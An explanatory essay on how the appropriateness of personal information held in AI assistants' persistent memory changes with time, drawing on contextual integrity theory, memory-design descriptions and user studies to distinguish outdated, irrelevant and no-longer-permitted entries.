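# How the appropriateness of stored personal information changes with time, and what AI agents should do about it

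## What AI agents store about people, and what makes its use appropriate

A doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. A friend who hears about a troubled marriage should not repeat it at work. Both are examples of information norms, the social rules about who may pass what information about whom, to whom, and on what terms. These norms may also depend on the age of the information. If so, it can later become wrong to hold, use or mention information that is true and was freely given.

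The question matters in practice for AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that converse with people and increasingly act for them as agents, such as by drafting an email or building a budget. In their first years, these programs started each conversation with no record of earlier ones. *Dreaming*, a June 2026 OpenAI announcement, dates the change to April 2024, when the company gave ChatGPT persistent memory, which is information that an AI system keeps from one conversation and can use in later ones. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot now have it too, so a remark someone typed two years ago can affect an answer today.

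### From conversation to entry and back

Talking to an assistant does not change the language model that writes its replies. Persistent memory is text that the software stores outside the model and later adds to the model's input.

The system first extracts details that look useful for later, either during a conversation or after it. In ChatGPT's original design, the model did this during the conversation by calling a tool named "bio", which could write, change or delete entries. The model wrote some entries because the user asked it to ("remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July") and others unprompted.

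The system usually stores short statements in plain language, such as a note that the user is vegetarian. Claude keeps short topic files that the user can open and edit. ChatGPT has moved away from separate entries. Instead, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming reads past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user.

When a new conversation begins, the software has to give the model the stored text again. The simplest way is to put all the stored statements before the user's new question. Based on system prompts that outsiders have extracted, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major assistants usually work this way. The model then receives the note about vegetarianism even when the question is about a spreadsheet. The alternative is retrieval, in which the software searches the store and inserts only what seems related to the question. Claude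 searches past chats like this, and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response.

AI agents can now draw on much more than what people type into a chat window. ChatGPT can use uploaded files and a connected Gmail account. Gemini can use a subscriber's email, photos, search history and YouTube history if the subscriber connects them, according to Google. The user model, meaning everything a system has stored or inferred about one person, can therefore contain more than any list the person sees. OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary may leave out details. Gemini users gained a page for viewing and editing what it remembers only in November 2026, according to *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026).

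Companies differ in what they let AI agents remember about users. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude can remember, including a user's role and projects, the people and places in the user's life, and preferences about style. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns them on, and leaves out criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers even if the user asks. OpenAI's page has no comparable list of exclusions, and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

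### What 2,050 entries contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what AI agents store about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their copies and donated them to the researchers. The researchers searched the files for the trace that ChatGPT's bio tool leaves when it updates memory, and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations with entries, about one in eleven user messages had produced one.

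Only 84 of these entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request, and the system created the other 96% without one. These figures come from a search for trigger words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". The trigger words given as examples are all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, though it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result.

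The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry using the legal definitions. It labeled 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and ethnic origin. But 54% of participants had special-category data in memory, and 35% had health information there. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless the user asked. These percentages are rough, since the model agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100 entries. The 28% figure is probably too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and an entry attached to someone's account arguably always qualifies.

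About half the entries (52%) recorded something psychological. Wishes and goals were the most common kind, appearing in 73% of these entries, while emotions appeared in 14%. One entry described a user's fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded that a user had been lonely despite having friends and family. Dash and colleagues take the high share of goals as a sign that ChatGPT favours lasting facts over passing ones, but some of their own samples don't fit this interpretation well. One records that a user is preparing for a job interview, which will be over in weeks, and its wording doesn't indicate when it will stop being true.

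Most entries matched what people had typed. GPT-4o checked each entry against the user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Someone who asked for bands like Nirvana got an entry saying that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were wrong because the supporting text was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o wasn't given.

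All of this describes the saved-memory design, which OpenAI now labels "legacy". Nobody has published a comparable count for the synthesised summary. That summary draws on whole chat histories without needing a cue, so it probably covers more personal information.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech, argues that privacy is respected when information flows follow the norms of their context. She calls this theory contextual integrity. A context is a sphere of social life, such as health care or education, with its own roles and purposes. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor gives up no privacy, because health care depends on that flow. Nissenbaum rejects the view that equates privacy with secrecy, which would count nearly all the entries described above as a loss of privacy.

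As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets it out, judging a flow means specifying five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a grade;
- the transmission principle, the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, or for one purpose only.

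The last is the least familiar, and it often determines whether a use is appropriate. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras remove reciprocity, because people can see the passers-by who see them but can't see who is watching through a camera. She is answering defenders of the cameras, who argue that anyone walking by could see the same people anyway.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Taheri, who is also disabled, told some of them about an assistant that had put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. The emails changed three parameters of the information flow, because the assistant became the sender, a correspondent became the recipient, and the fact was shared on terms she had never agreed to. Suppose the assistant had instead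 used the fact to keep its questions short enough to answer in a word or two. The subject and the information type would be the same, but this flow would be appropriate because the recipient would still be the assistant she had told, and the fact would be serving the sort of purpose for which people disclose such things.

Taheri and colleagues also found that a disclosure to an assistant has two recipients: the program, which does not get impatient or shocked, and the company that stores the data. Participants judged the same disclosure differently depending on which recipient they had in mind. The researchers argue that memory also changes the transmission principle, because what a person said for one task, and expected to be forgotten afterwards, now persists and can reappear in any context. Participants were relieved not to have to repeat themselves but disliked having their information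 carried beyond the original task.

For Nissenbaum, an information flow that breaks a norm can still be acceptable, since some new flows are better than the old rule. A breach requires evaluating the interests at stake, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. An online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context*, adds the case in which no existing norm covers the flow. They call this a lacuna, and it needs the same evaluation. Much of what assistants do with memory plausibly falls into this category, because people have long experience of what a friend or a doctor may bring up after three years but very little of what a program may.

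### Holding, using and mentioning

Nissenbaum built contextual integrity around flows of information from one party to another. But an agent can keep a memory entry for years without sharing it, and the entry can influence an answer without appearing in it, so it helps to distinguish three acts. Holding is keeping the entry at all. Silent use is letting it shape an answer that never refers to it, as when a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and gets no meat dishes. Mentioning is stating the fact, to the user or to someone else.

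Keeping information, using it and mentioning it can each have their own norm. A doctor may keep a record of a patient's overdose and let it guide prescriptions for decades, but it would be cruel to bring it up at the start of every appointment. Sometimes it is kinder for an agent to mention the assumption behind an answer, because the user can then correct an assumption that would otherwise be hard to detect. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of a personalised answer underneath it, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

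The products already separate the three acts to some extent. Claude's "Pause memory" setting keeps all entries but stops Claude from using them. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as one example of a user preference. To follow it, the system has to store Stan's name and apply the instruction whenever Stan might come up. Erasing every trace of Stan from memory would also erase the instruction, and the system could then bring Stan up again after reading an old email that contains the name.

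Removing stored information can take more work than users may expect. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Claude's earlier design removed deleted conversations from its running summary, but Anthropic states that under the current design, entries remain after the conversation they came from expires or the user deletes it. An entry can therefore outlast the only record of why the user shared the information.

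Nissenbaum's five parameters fit mentions of stored information best, because a mention is a flow, and fit silent use less well. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a parameter, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded", because one company can buy another and acquire its data even where norms would have restricted or barred a transfer between them. Persistent memory is another reason to add it, because the assistant that uses an old fact is often the same one that received it.

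Current models often use stored facts where they are irrelevant. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of invented but realistic memories about a user, then asked questions about an unrelated part of the user's life. For the median model, irrelevant memories distorted the response in 53% of the 200 cases. The researchers had searched for cases that cause models to fail, so the rate in everyday use is presumably lower.

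In those failures, a fact appears in the wrong context. The age of information raises a different problem, because information can get older while the context stays the same. Suppose a woman going through a divorce tells an assistant that she is drinking heavily and asks for help with her sleep. Five years later, she asks the same assistant about sleep again. It is still true that she drank heavily during the divorce, and this may still be relevant to the advice. The subject, sender, recipient and information type have not changed, and she has never withdrawn her permission. Theorists disagree about whether time should be one of the parameters, but many people would feel that the assistant should no longer mention her drinking, and some that it should no longer have the entry. Can a use that was appropriate when the information was given become inappropriate only because time has passed?

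## Three ways stored information goes out of date

An old entry in an assistant's memory can be false, useless or unwelcome. People call all of these "out of date", but they have different causes and need different remedies, so it helps to name them separately:

- Information is factually outdated if it was true when the system stored it and is no longer true.
- Information is no longer relevant if it may still be true but no longer helps the purpose for which the system kept it.
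- Information has lapsed permission if it may be true and useful, but norms no longer allow the system to hold, use or mention it.

European regulators already make similar distinctions. After the 2014 Google Spain judgment, which let people have some old search results about themselves removed, they wrote criteria for handling removal requests. Vijfvinkel's *Technology and the right to be forgotten* quotes several of these. One covers information that has become inaccurate because it is out of date, and another covers relevance, which the regulators call "closely related to the data's age". The regulators also consider whether someone agreed to the original publication and later could not withdraw that consent. Permission can also lapse without anyone trying to withdraw it.

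### Four facts over five years

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that he is taking antibiotics that week, his partner Dana pays the bills, he stopped drinking after a bad year, and he is allergic to penicillin. The assistant saves all four facts, and he keeps using it for five years without checking what it has stored.

The entry "the user is taking antibiotics" becomes false on a predictable date, when he finishes the course. Storing "the user took antibiotics" with the month and year would have prevented this, but dating a statement doesn't keep it relevant. By March, the antibiotics have no bearing on anything he asks. He wouldn't mind the assistant knowing about them, so permission isn't a problem.

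"Dana pays the bills" stays true until an event changes it. In the third year the couple separate. He never tells the assistant, but he asks it about one-bedroom flats and about setting up a payment to the electricity company. An assistant that misses these hints will keep suggesting that he check with Dana. Benchmarks such as *STALE* (2026) measure this failure to notice hints.

Permission to mention a fact can lapse while the fact remains true and relevant. Suppose an assistant has stored an entry about a man's bad year of drinking, and he hasn't drunk since. The entry is still relevant whenever he asks for a recipe or a restaurant. In the first few months he was glad when the assistant asked how he was coping. In the fifth year he asks for help with a wedding menu, and he would be embarrassed if the answer began with his history with alcohol. The assistant no longer has permission to mention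 that year, but the man may still be happy for it to use the entry silently, by leaving wine out of his recipes.

The user's penicillin allergy may not come up for five years, until he asks about an infection while travelling. Some people lose a penicillin allergy, but it takes a medical test to find out. If the entry is old, the agent could suggest a test, but it should still remember the allergy.

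Being false, irrelevant and impermissible can also occur together, or in pairs:

| Still true? | Still relevant? | Still permitted? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The penicillin allergy |
| No | Yes | Yes | An old home address, when a visa form asks for every address in the past five years |
| Yes | No | Yes | The course of antibiotics, stored with its date |
| Yes | Yes | No | The bad year, mentioned in advice about a wedding menu |
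| No | No | Yes | "The user is taking antibiotics", a month later |
| No | Yes | No | Dana's old salary, shared for a joint budget, when he wants to estimate what Dana could pay him after the separation |
| Yes | No | No | A friend's diagnosis, which he mentioned only to choose a get-well present |

A system that checked only whether its entries were true would keep the friend's diagnosis and continue to mention the bad year. Correcting an entry can make things worse. If the assistant updated Dana's salary to the current figure, the entry would be accurate again, but the breach of Dana's privacy would be more serious.

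### What changes when time passes

All four entries are the same age throughout the five years, so age alone can't explain why they turn out so differently.

In *Review of Research on Privacy Decision Making from a Time Perspective*, Jiang and Jarvenpaa (2021) reviewed 37 papers and distinguished duration from timing. Duration is how long something has lasted, such as the months since someone posted a photo. Timing is when something happens, which people can mark by the calendar or by an event such as a graduation. The papers suggest that people become less willing to share a post as it gets older, which Jiang and Jarvenpaa attribute to its declining relevance and growing audience. Most of this research concerns social media, where a post's audience grows as its author adds friends. A private memory entry has no such audience, so only the loss of relevance clearly applies to assistants.

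An event can have the same effect much faster. In one of the reviewed papers, people did not consider colleagues at a law firm a suitable audience for photos of college parties. A graduate who joins a law firm in September might therefore want to hide a party photo from June, while a friend who is still a student leaves up photos from three years ago.

The age of the entry about Dana is only evidence that someone else may have started paying the bills. Suppose one couple in ten changes who pays the bills each year. Without other evidence, the entry would have a 90% chance of being true after one year and a 59% chance after five. But if the user mentioned last week that Dana had just paid the gas bill, the assistant could again be almost certain that the entry was true, despite its age.

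The purpose for storing information can be complete long before any sensible time limit on keeping it. A passport number may stay valid for ten years, but if the user gave it to the assistant only to book one flight, the reason for keeping it ends with the trip. Meg Leta Ambrose explains in *Speaking of forgetting* (2014) that Europe's 1995 data protection rules required a company to stop keeping data once it had no legal basis for processing them, and that completing the purpose of collection could end that basis.

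The drinking entry goes out of date when the person changes, which may not happen on any particular day. One person might stop thinking of himself as in recovery after six months, while another might still count the days after ten years and be pleased when someone remembers the anniversary. An assistant that stopped mentioning sobriety after a fixed period would stop too late for the first and too early for the second. Elapsed time is least reliable as a proxy here, because the entry's appropriateness depends on how the person now sees the past, and an assistant may have few signs of that.

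Sometimes a rule makes elapsed time alone decide whether information can be shared. If a donor gives letters to an archive on condition that they stay closed for 50 years, they open then whether or not anything else has changed. The donor probably chose 50 years because most of the people named in the letters would be dead by then. A fixed period is a sensible proxy when the event that matters is hard to observe and people know roughly when it tends to happen. It is a poor proxy in Dana's case, because some couples separate within months and others never do.

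### Decay, expiry, release and revival

Personal information can become less appropriate to use as it ages, but how much age matters depends on the information. *The Right to Be Forgotten* (Weber, 2011) argues that the older the information, the more likely it is that personal interests outweigh public ones. *You Are What Google Says You Are* (Ambrose, 2012) gives three reasons why information loses value over time: it may no longer describe the present accurately, it may lose its context, and it may become irrelevant. The paper also describes how Google changed about 35% of its searches in 2011 to favour recent pages where users wanted them. An old page is fine for a bread recipe but not for the score of a game in progress.

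A model by the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor helps to compare the possibilities. In *The Right to be Forgotten*, Sartor (2014) weighs the interests that a use of information promotes, B(t), against the interests that it harms, H(t), over time. The use is justified while B(t) is greater than H(t). Sartor calls the point at which H(t) overtakes B(t) the "reversal-time".

The two curves can also cross in the other direction, or more than once. In decay, B(t) falls gradually, or H(t) rises gradually, until the use is no longer justified. Mentioning the user's bad year is a plausible example. In expiry, the change is sudden, as when the user finishes his antibiotics. In release, H(t) starts above B(t) and then drops below it, so a use that was wrong becomes acceptable. In revival, a use that was no longer justified becomes justified again. For the penicillin allergy, the curves never cross.

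Expiry is the easiest pattern to build into software. *Towards Self-organizing Personal Knowledge Assistants in Evolving Corporate Memories* (2023) describes the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's proposal to give each piece of information an expiration date, after which a system deletes it unless the user renews it. According to Ambrose, Jean-François Blanchette and Deborah Johnson had earlier suggested sorting records by lifespan into permanent, long-term, medium-term and "flash". Both proposals suit facts whose lifespan is known at the start. The allergy would be permanent and the antibiotics would be flash. No lifespan clearly fits the entry about Dana, and if the allergy expired by default, one missed renewal could be dangerous.

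Release occurs whenever people keep a secret for a limited time. Suppose the user plans a surprise party for Dana, who sometimes uses the same assistant. Telling Dana about the booking the day before the party would ruin the surprise, but mentioning it the day after would be harmless. Archives also keep some records closed temporarily. *The Right to Be Forgotten* (Vavra, 2018) notes that donors' agreements and various statutes have long required archivists to restrict access to some records. When a temporary restriction ends, researchers may read papers that were off limits the day before.

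Appropriateness can also rise and then fall. A woman who tells her assistant early in her pregnancy that she is pregnant may not want it to mention this in messages to her colleagues. After she announces the pregnancy, the assistant can mention it freely. If she then loses the pregnancy, a cheerful reminder about prams would be painful. These changes can all happen within a few months, and the assistant could infer almost none of them from the age of the entry.

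Revival is most familiar from public life, where an old conviction that may have been nobody's business can become important to voters when the person runs for office. Vavra describes two requests from Google's public examples that fit this pattern. Google removed results about a teacher's old conviction for a minor crime, but refused to remove recent articles about a high-ranking public official's decades-old conviction. The two cases differ in more than the person's job, since the official's crime may have been more serious and the articles about it were new. Still, the official's case shows that a decades-old conviction can remain in search results.

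Private information can also become relevant again. In the fifth year, the user might tell the assistant that he is tempted to drink again and ask what helped him last time. He now wants the assistant to remember the bad year, though he would have been embarrassed to see it mentioned in advice about a wedding menu. The old course of antibiotics could also matter again if a doctor wants to know which drugs he has taken safely, since he can't take penicillin. If the assistant had deleted either entry when it stopped being useful, it couldn't help with that question.

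### Ambrose's information life cycle

Ambrose, who now publishes as Meg Leta Jones, has proposed a life cycle for online information that allows for more than simple decline. *It's About Time*, a 2013 law review article, describes its phases in terms of information needs, so they depend on who needs the information and what for, as well as on how old it is. Jones's later book *Ctrl+Z* distinguishes, roughly, between immediate users, who need information for something they are doing now, and remote users, such as historians, who come to it much later. Information that no longer serves these needs well is "expired". Keeping it easy to find can harm the people who rely on it as well as the person it describes. Jones considers these harms "rarely justified under a life-cycle approach" (quoted in a review of *Ctrl+Z*).

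The life cycle fits the antibiotics well. The assistant's immediate need for the information lasts one week, after which the information expires unless a doctor later asks about it. The life cycle also fits the penicillin allergy, because the immediate need lasts as long as the allergy does. For the entry about Dana, it correctly implies that the need ends when the arrangement ends, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen. According to the review, Jones accepts this limit. The review notes that it is hard to know in advance how information will decay.

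The drinking entry fits less well. The assistant has an immediate use for it in every question about recipes or restaurants throughout the five years, so it would never expire if only the assistant's needs counted. Ambrose's *You Are What Google Says You Are* warns that old information may no longer accurately reflect someone who has changed, but it is still true that the user stopped drinking after a bad year. The user objects to hearing about it, and a life cycle would have to give weight to that objection as well as to the needs of whoever uses the information.

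The life cycle also omits the period when information exists but nobody may pass it on yet, as with plans for a surprise party or records in a sealed archive. It has little reason to include this period because it is about information that is already online. *It's About Time* does cover revival, discussing "revived interest" as a specific issue. An expired record can therefore become useful again, although this makes the process less like a life cycle, in which nothing returns to an earlier stage.

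Ambrose's argument also relies on the tendency of online information to disappear by itself. *It's About Time* cites a study in which 59% of web content was gone after a week and 85% after a year. A saved memory entry isn't lost when a website closes or a link breaks. It can last as long as the account does unless the user or the software removes it, so an assistant has to deliberately choose what to do with old information, which is often left to chance on the web.

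Letting every entry fade at the same rate would be simplest, but it treats decay as the only pattern. If an assistant halved each entry's weight every year, the entry about the user's antibiotics would still have 99% of its weight a week later, when he had finished them. The entry about his penicillin allergy would have only 3% after five years.

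## Whether information norms depend on time in their own right

Contextual integrity has five parameters, and none of them is the age of the information. One way to test whether age should be a sixth is to hold the five fixed, change only how much time has passed, and see whether the judgment of appropriateness changes.

Suppose a woman has a panic attack before giving a talk and tells her assistant about it that evening. The next day she asks for help with another talk, and the assistant suggests arriving early because of what happened. Most people would find this considerate. Now suppose she doesn't ask for help with another talk until ten years later, and the assistant makes the same suggestion for the same reason. Many people would find this unsettling, even though the subject, sender, recipient and information type are the same and she never attached any conditions to what she said.

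Researchers have little direct evidence on cases like this. In 2021, Jiang and Jarvenpaa noted that nobody had systematically examined how time affects privacy decisions. The closest test is a survey by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, summarised in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026). In it, 598 people judged invented cases in which AI-generated statements about a person's present, near future or distant future went to recipients such as advertisers or medical teams. Respondents found it more appropriate to share statements about times closer to the present. But predictions about the distant future are also less certain, so respondents may have been objecting to guesswork. The survey also didn't cover old facts.

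The panic attack example has a similar confound, because other things usually change in ten years. The woman has probably become a more confident speaker, and may have forgotten telling the assistant about the attack. Suppose she fell into a coma that night and woke ten years later. The attack would feel to her as if it had happened the day before, and a mention of it would seem no more intrusive than it would have the next morning. But if she had treatment and recovered within three months, a mention in the fourth month might already be unwelcome. This suggests that the interval matters mainly because of what tends to happen during it.

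A defender of contextual integrity can say that the appropriateness of stored information changes because time is part of the transmission principle, or because time changes people's roles and contexts. The alternative is to treat time as a separate condition.

### Information given for now

People often share information with an unstated time limit in mind. On this view, the woman told her assistant about the panic attack for use only while she was dealing with it, so the first mention respected her terms but the second broke them. The time limit is part of the transmission principle, so the test didn't hold all five parameters fixed.

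Some users do think this way. One of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees wanted to be able to tell an assistant "you can forget this after I'm done with it", and suggested keeping information for at most a year. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. They argue that information's usefulness in one conversation doesn't by itself justify keeping it afterwards. They recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the incidents can't show how common the wish is. Some of these people may also have simply regretted what they said, which is different from having shared it only for a limited time or purpose.

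Current systems often lose the terms on which information was shared. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health information in ChatGPT's logs and memory, reports that the process that writes memories strips out the user's intent and any words about time, which it calls "temporal compression". For example, a question about coping with panic attacks this week could be stored as an entry that the user has panic attacks, without the date or the reason for asking.

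A system that kept every word would still have to work out the terms when the user stated none. The main reason to think the woman's implied time limit ran out during the ten years is that the mention now seems wrong, so citing the limit would only restate that judgment, not explain it. Asking her might not help either. *Temporal Drift in Privacy Recall* (2025) proposes that people forget the exact audience they chose for a social media post and rely on a general impression, usually of a larger audience. If people forget time limits in the same way, she might report looser terms than she had in mind.

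People may also be unable to set the terms in advance. In the study by Taheri and colleagues, one participant rejected a control for choosing which messages to remember, because nobody could specify beforehand when a fact would be relevant. The researchers conclude that the norm "lives in the future context". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, instead requires information flows to stay appropriate to the context in which the system wrote the memory. That original context matters, since someone who shares a fact for one purpose can fairly object if the assistant uses it for another. But it can't be the only standard, because the man who is tempted to drink again after five years wants his assistant to remember what helped him last time, even if he originally expected it to forget.

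### Changed roles and changed contexts

People's relationships can also change over time. Dana's salary became off limits after the separation because the user was then a former partner, the same recipient in a different role. The separation changed the norm, regardless of how many years had passed. This fits the theory well, because Nissenbaum (2007) describes people as acting in particular capacities within social contexts, not simply as individuals.

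Memory can also mix different periods of someone's life. Researchers call the merging of previously separate audiences on social media "context collapse", and *Time Collapse in Social Media* (2018) extends the idea from audiences to time. Taheri and colleagues see a version of this in assistants. An assistant can store what someone wrote as a student alongside what she writes as a manager, and use both to answer her.

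*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) applies contextual integrity to memory across conversations and explains the harm as "contextual migration". In its main example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot never mentions cancer, but its draft refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that each step could be lawful and the harm would come from the whole chain.

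This account convincingly explains how information can do harm by moving between contexts, but the harm would be the same if the insurance form came the next morning. The account also gives no reason to object if the survivor asks for health advice again ten years later and the chatbot brings up the old fear, because the information has stayed in the context of health advice. The panic attack is similar, because the woman mentioned it in connection with one talk and the assistant brings it up in connection with another.

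Roles in contextual integrity are social positions, such as patient or teacher, that come with norms other people know, so her growth from nervous beginner to experienced speaker is not a change of role. If every personal change counted as one, a change of role could be used to explain any verdict, and the role parameter would no longer help anyone reach one. Yuxing Yang proposed a narrower change at the 2026 symposium, treating the subject's age as an attribute that affects what is appropriate. Yang has so far looked mainly at prompts to repost old material. Others at the symposium pointed out that people's reactions to these prompts might reflect nostalgia or the platform's design, which are hard to separate from age.

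### Novotny's temporal contextual integrity

Alexander Novotny, an information privacy specialist who trained in Vienna, treats time as a condition of its own. *Being Forgotten on the Internet* (2016) presents his theory of temporal contextual integrity, which combines Nissenbaum's work with Michael Walzer's theory of separate spheres of justice and with Heidegger's and Ricoeur's philosophy of time. The theory has three axioms:

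- People are constantly changing.
- People have a privacy interest in information about them even when it is public.
- Information norms govern every area of life.

In support of the first axiom, Novotny and Spiekermann (2020) note in *Oblivion of Online Reputation* that Americans average 11 jobs and 12 changes of home in a lifetime, while the online record of what they did stays the same. The second axiom is necessary because old information can do harm in public. For example, the man who brought the Google Spain case objected to search results that led to twelve-year-old newspaper articles about his finances. The third comes from Nissenbaum's original theory, which holds that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow" (quoted in Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). If all three are true, a person can outgrow a public record and still have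 a claim about what others do with it.

Novotny then sets two conditions. One is that information must carry its temporal context, and that anyone who sees the information must be able to see this context too. A system can store a date and still fail this condition. Novotny and Spiekermann found that online labour markets mostly printed review dates in small grey type, which employers could easily miss. *Signs of Time* (2015) describes the resulting harm on social networks, where a profile that mixes old and recent posts can show its owner in a false light even if each post is accurate. In the same way, "the user has panic attacks" is misleading after ten years, while "the user had a panic attack before a talk in 2026" is not. Novotny recognises that this condition reduces privacy, because precise dates reveal more about someone's life.

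The other condition is that people respect "norms of being forgotten", which prevent old information from surfacing unexpectedly. Nissenbaum's early version of contextual integrity had norms of appropriateness, governing what is fitting to reveal in a context, and norms of distribution, governing how information may move. Novotny adds a temporal version of each. Norms of temporal appropriateness govern whether information from the past is still fitting to use or reveal, and norms of temporal distribution govern whether it may pass from an earlier period into a later one. An employer who held a six-year-old review against a designer would plausibly break a norm of temporal appropriateness, and a platform that kept sending the review to new employers would break one of temporal distribution.

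Novotny and Spiekermann tried to measure one such norm. In their survey of 494 people from a student population, 82.8% considered reviews of freelance workers outdated after three years, and 93.3% after five. The researchers call this a community consensus about when to stop judging people by their reviews. But calling a review outdated doesn't mean that nobody should use it. The reasons they give for this judgment include workers learning, gaining experience and changing in motivation, which are mostly reasons to think that an old review is no longer accurate. The survey is therefore better evidence that reviews become factually outdated than that using them becomes inappropriate.

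*Oblivion on the Web*, an earlier study of user needs, suggested that intelligent agents could track what people had disclosed and stop past episodes from surfacing unexpectedly. AI agents with persistent memory could now do this, but they are also a new way for past episodes to surface.

### What depends on the choice

The choice makes little formal difference. Contextual integrity can be written as a rule that takes five inputs and returns a verdict, and Novotny's theory in effect adds a sixth, the age of the information. Since a transmission principle can be any condition on a flow, "in confidence" and "within three years" can be combined into the single principle "in confidence and within three years". Any rule with six inputs can therefore be rewritten as a rule with five. Computer scientists who write privacy rules in temporal logic already express conditions like this.

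Treating time as a separate condition is more natural when the subject never disclosed the information. A client wrote the review of the freelancer, so the freelancer never set a time limit on its use. Four years later, the platform, the employer and the freelancer still have the same roles, and only the review's age has changed. Facts that an assistant infers are similar. If it concludes from a user's late-night messages that she is depressed, she never told it so, and there are no terms of disclosure to interpret.

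An accepted time limit can also protect people to whom the reason for it doesn't apply. Suppose employers agree to ignore reviews after three years because workers change. A worker who hasn't changed can still object when an employer uses a four-year-old review, just as a donor's family can object if an archive opens sealed letters a year early. In these cases time matters in its own right, because the norm refers to it. No such norm exists yet for assistants and panic attacks. Until one does, the ten years are mostly evidence that something else has probably changed, and the coma case shows that this evidence can be wrong.

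The three views also require different things from software. If time belongs in the transmission principle, the system has to record the user's terms when she speaks, and users may not want to state them. Taheri and colleagues discussed a memory control on each message with eight people, and four declined it. If time works through roles, the system has to notice separations and new jobs, which users often don't announce. A rule about the information's age needs only its date and a limit for each kind of information.

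The views differ most when the user sets no terms. If only stated terms can end permission, the information she shared stays available indefinitely. If permission has an age limit, it ends at that limit unless something renews it. Since few people will set terms for every remark, the default could affect more information than any setting they choose.

### When the norm itself changes

Attitudes to panic attacks could also change. By 2036 people might discuss them at work as freely as back pain, and it might then be fine for an assistant to mention a panic attack from any year. This is different from information ageing under a stable norm, although in both cases a mention would be judged differently in 2036 than in 2026.

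To separate the effect of information's age from a change in the norm, researchers could ask people in 2026 about a recent panic attack and a ten-year-old one, then repeat the questions in 2036. A difference between answers about the recent and old attacks in the same year would be an effect of age. A difference between the 2026 and 2036 answers about a recent attack would suggest that the norm had changed. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) reports something like the second comparison, a survey experiment run in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022 and May 2023. Respondents rated how appropriate hypothetical uses of data were. The cases differed in the type of data, the recipient and the conditions of use, but not in the data's age, so the experiment can help to track changing norms but can't show how age affects them.

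When norms change, it can be unclear which ones apply to information from before the change. Someone who confided in ChatGPT in 2023 was talking to a program that did not remember earlier conversations. If a memory summary now draws on that conversation, this may fit what people expect of assistants today but still violate the terms on which the person spoke. This is the strongest case for the view that time belongs in the transmission principle, because that view gives a reason to honour the earlier expectation.

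### Judging by a snapshot

Contextual integrity begins with the norms that people already have. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), who defend the theory in *Position*, say that these norms are always changing but that an analysis "focuses on a snapshot". At the 2026 symposium, Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo criticised the theory for treating privacy decisions as static or considering only one slice of time. They propose modelling a range of possible judgments instead. When they asked 500 people about 96 scenarios involving language models, the answers varied substantially between people and between contexts. This suggests that there may be no single clear norm even at one moment.

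A snapshot of norms is especially questionable when a technology has shaped those norms. The legal scholar Lisa Austin has argued that once a society gets used to public surveillance, a theory based on established norms can't explain what is wrong with the surveillance. AI memory could have the same effect. If assistants spend ten years bringing up everything they know, people in 2036 may see nothing odd in an assistant mentioning an old panic attack.

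Defenders reply that established norms are only the starting point. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity* (Kumar et al., 2024) divides the method into five steps that describe a practice and four that evaluate it. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes and values of its context. A norm that let assistants mention old panic attacks could fail this test even if everyone were used to it. The assistant's purpose is to help, and people who expect it to bring up every bad week again may stop asking for help.

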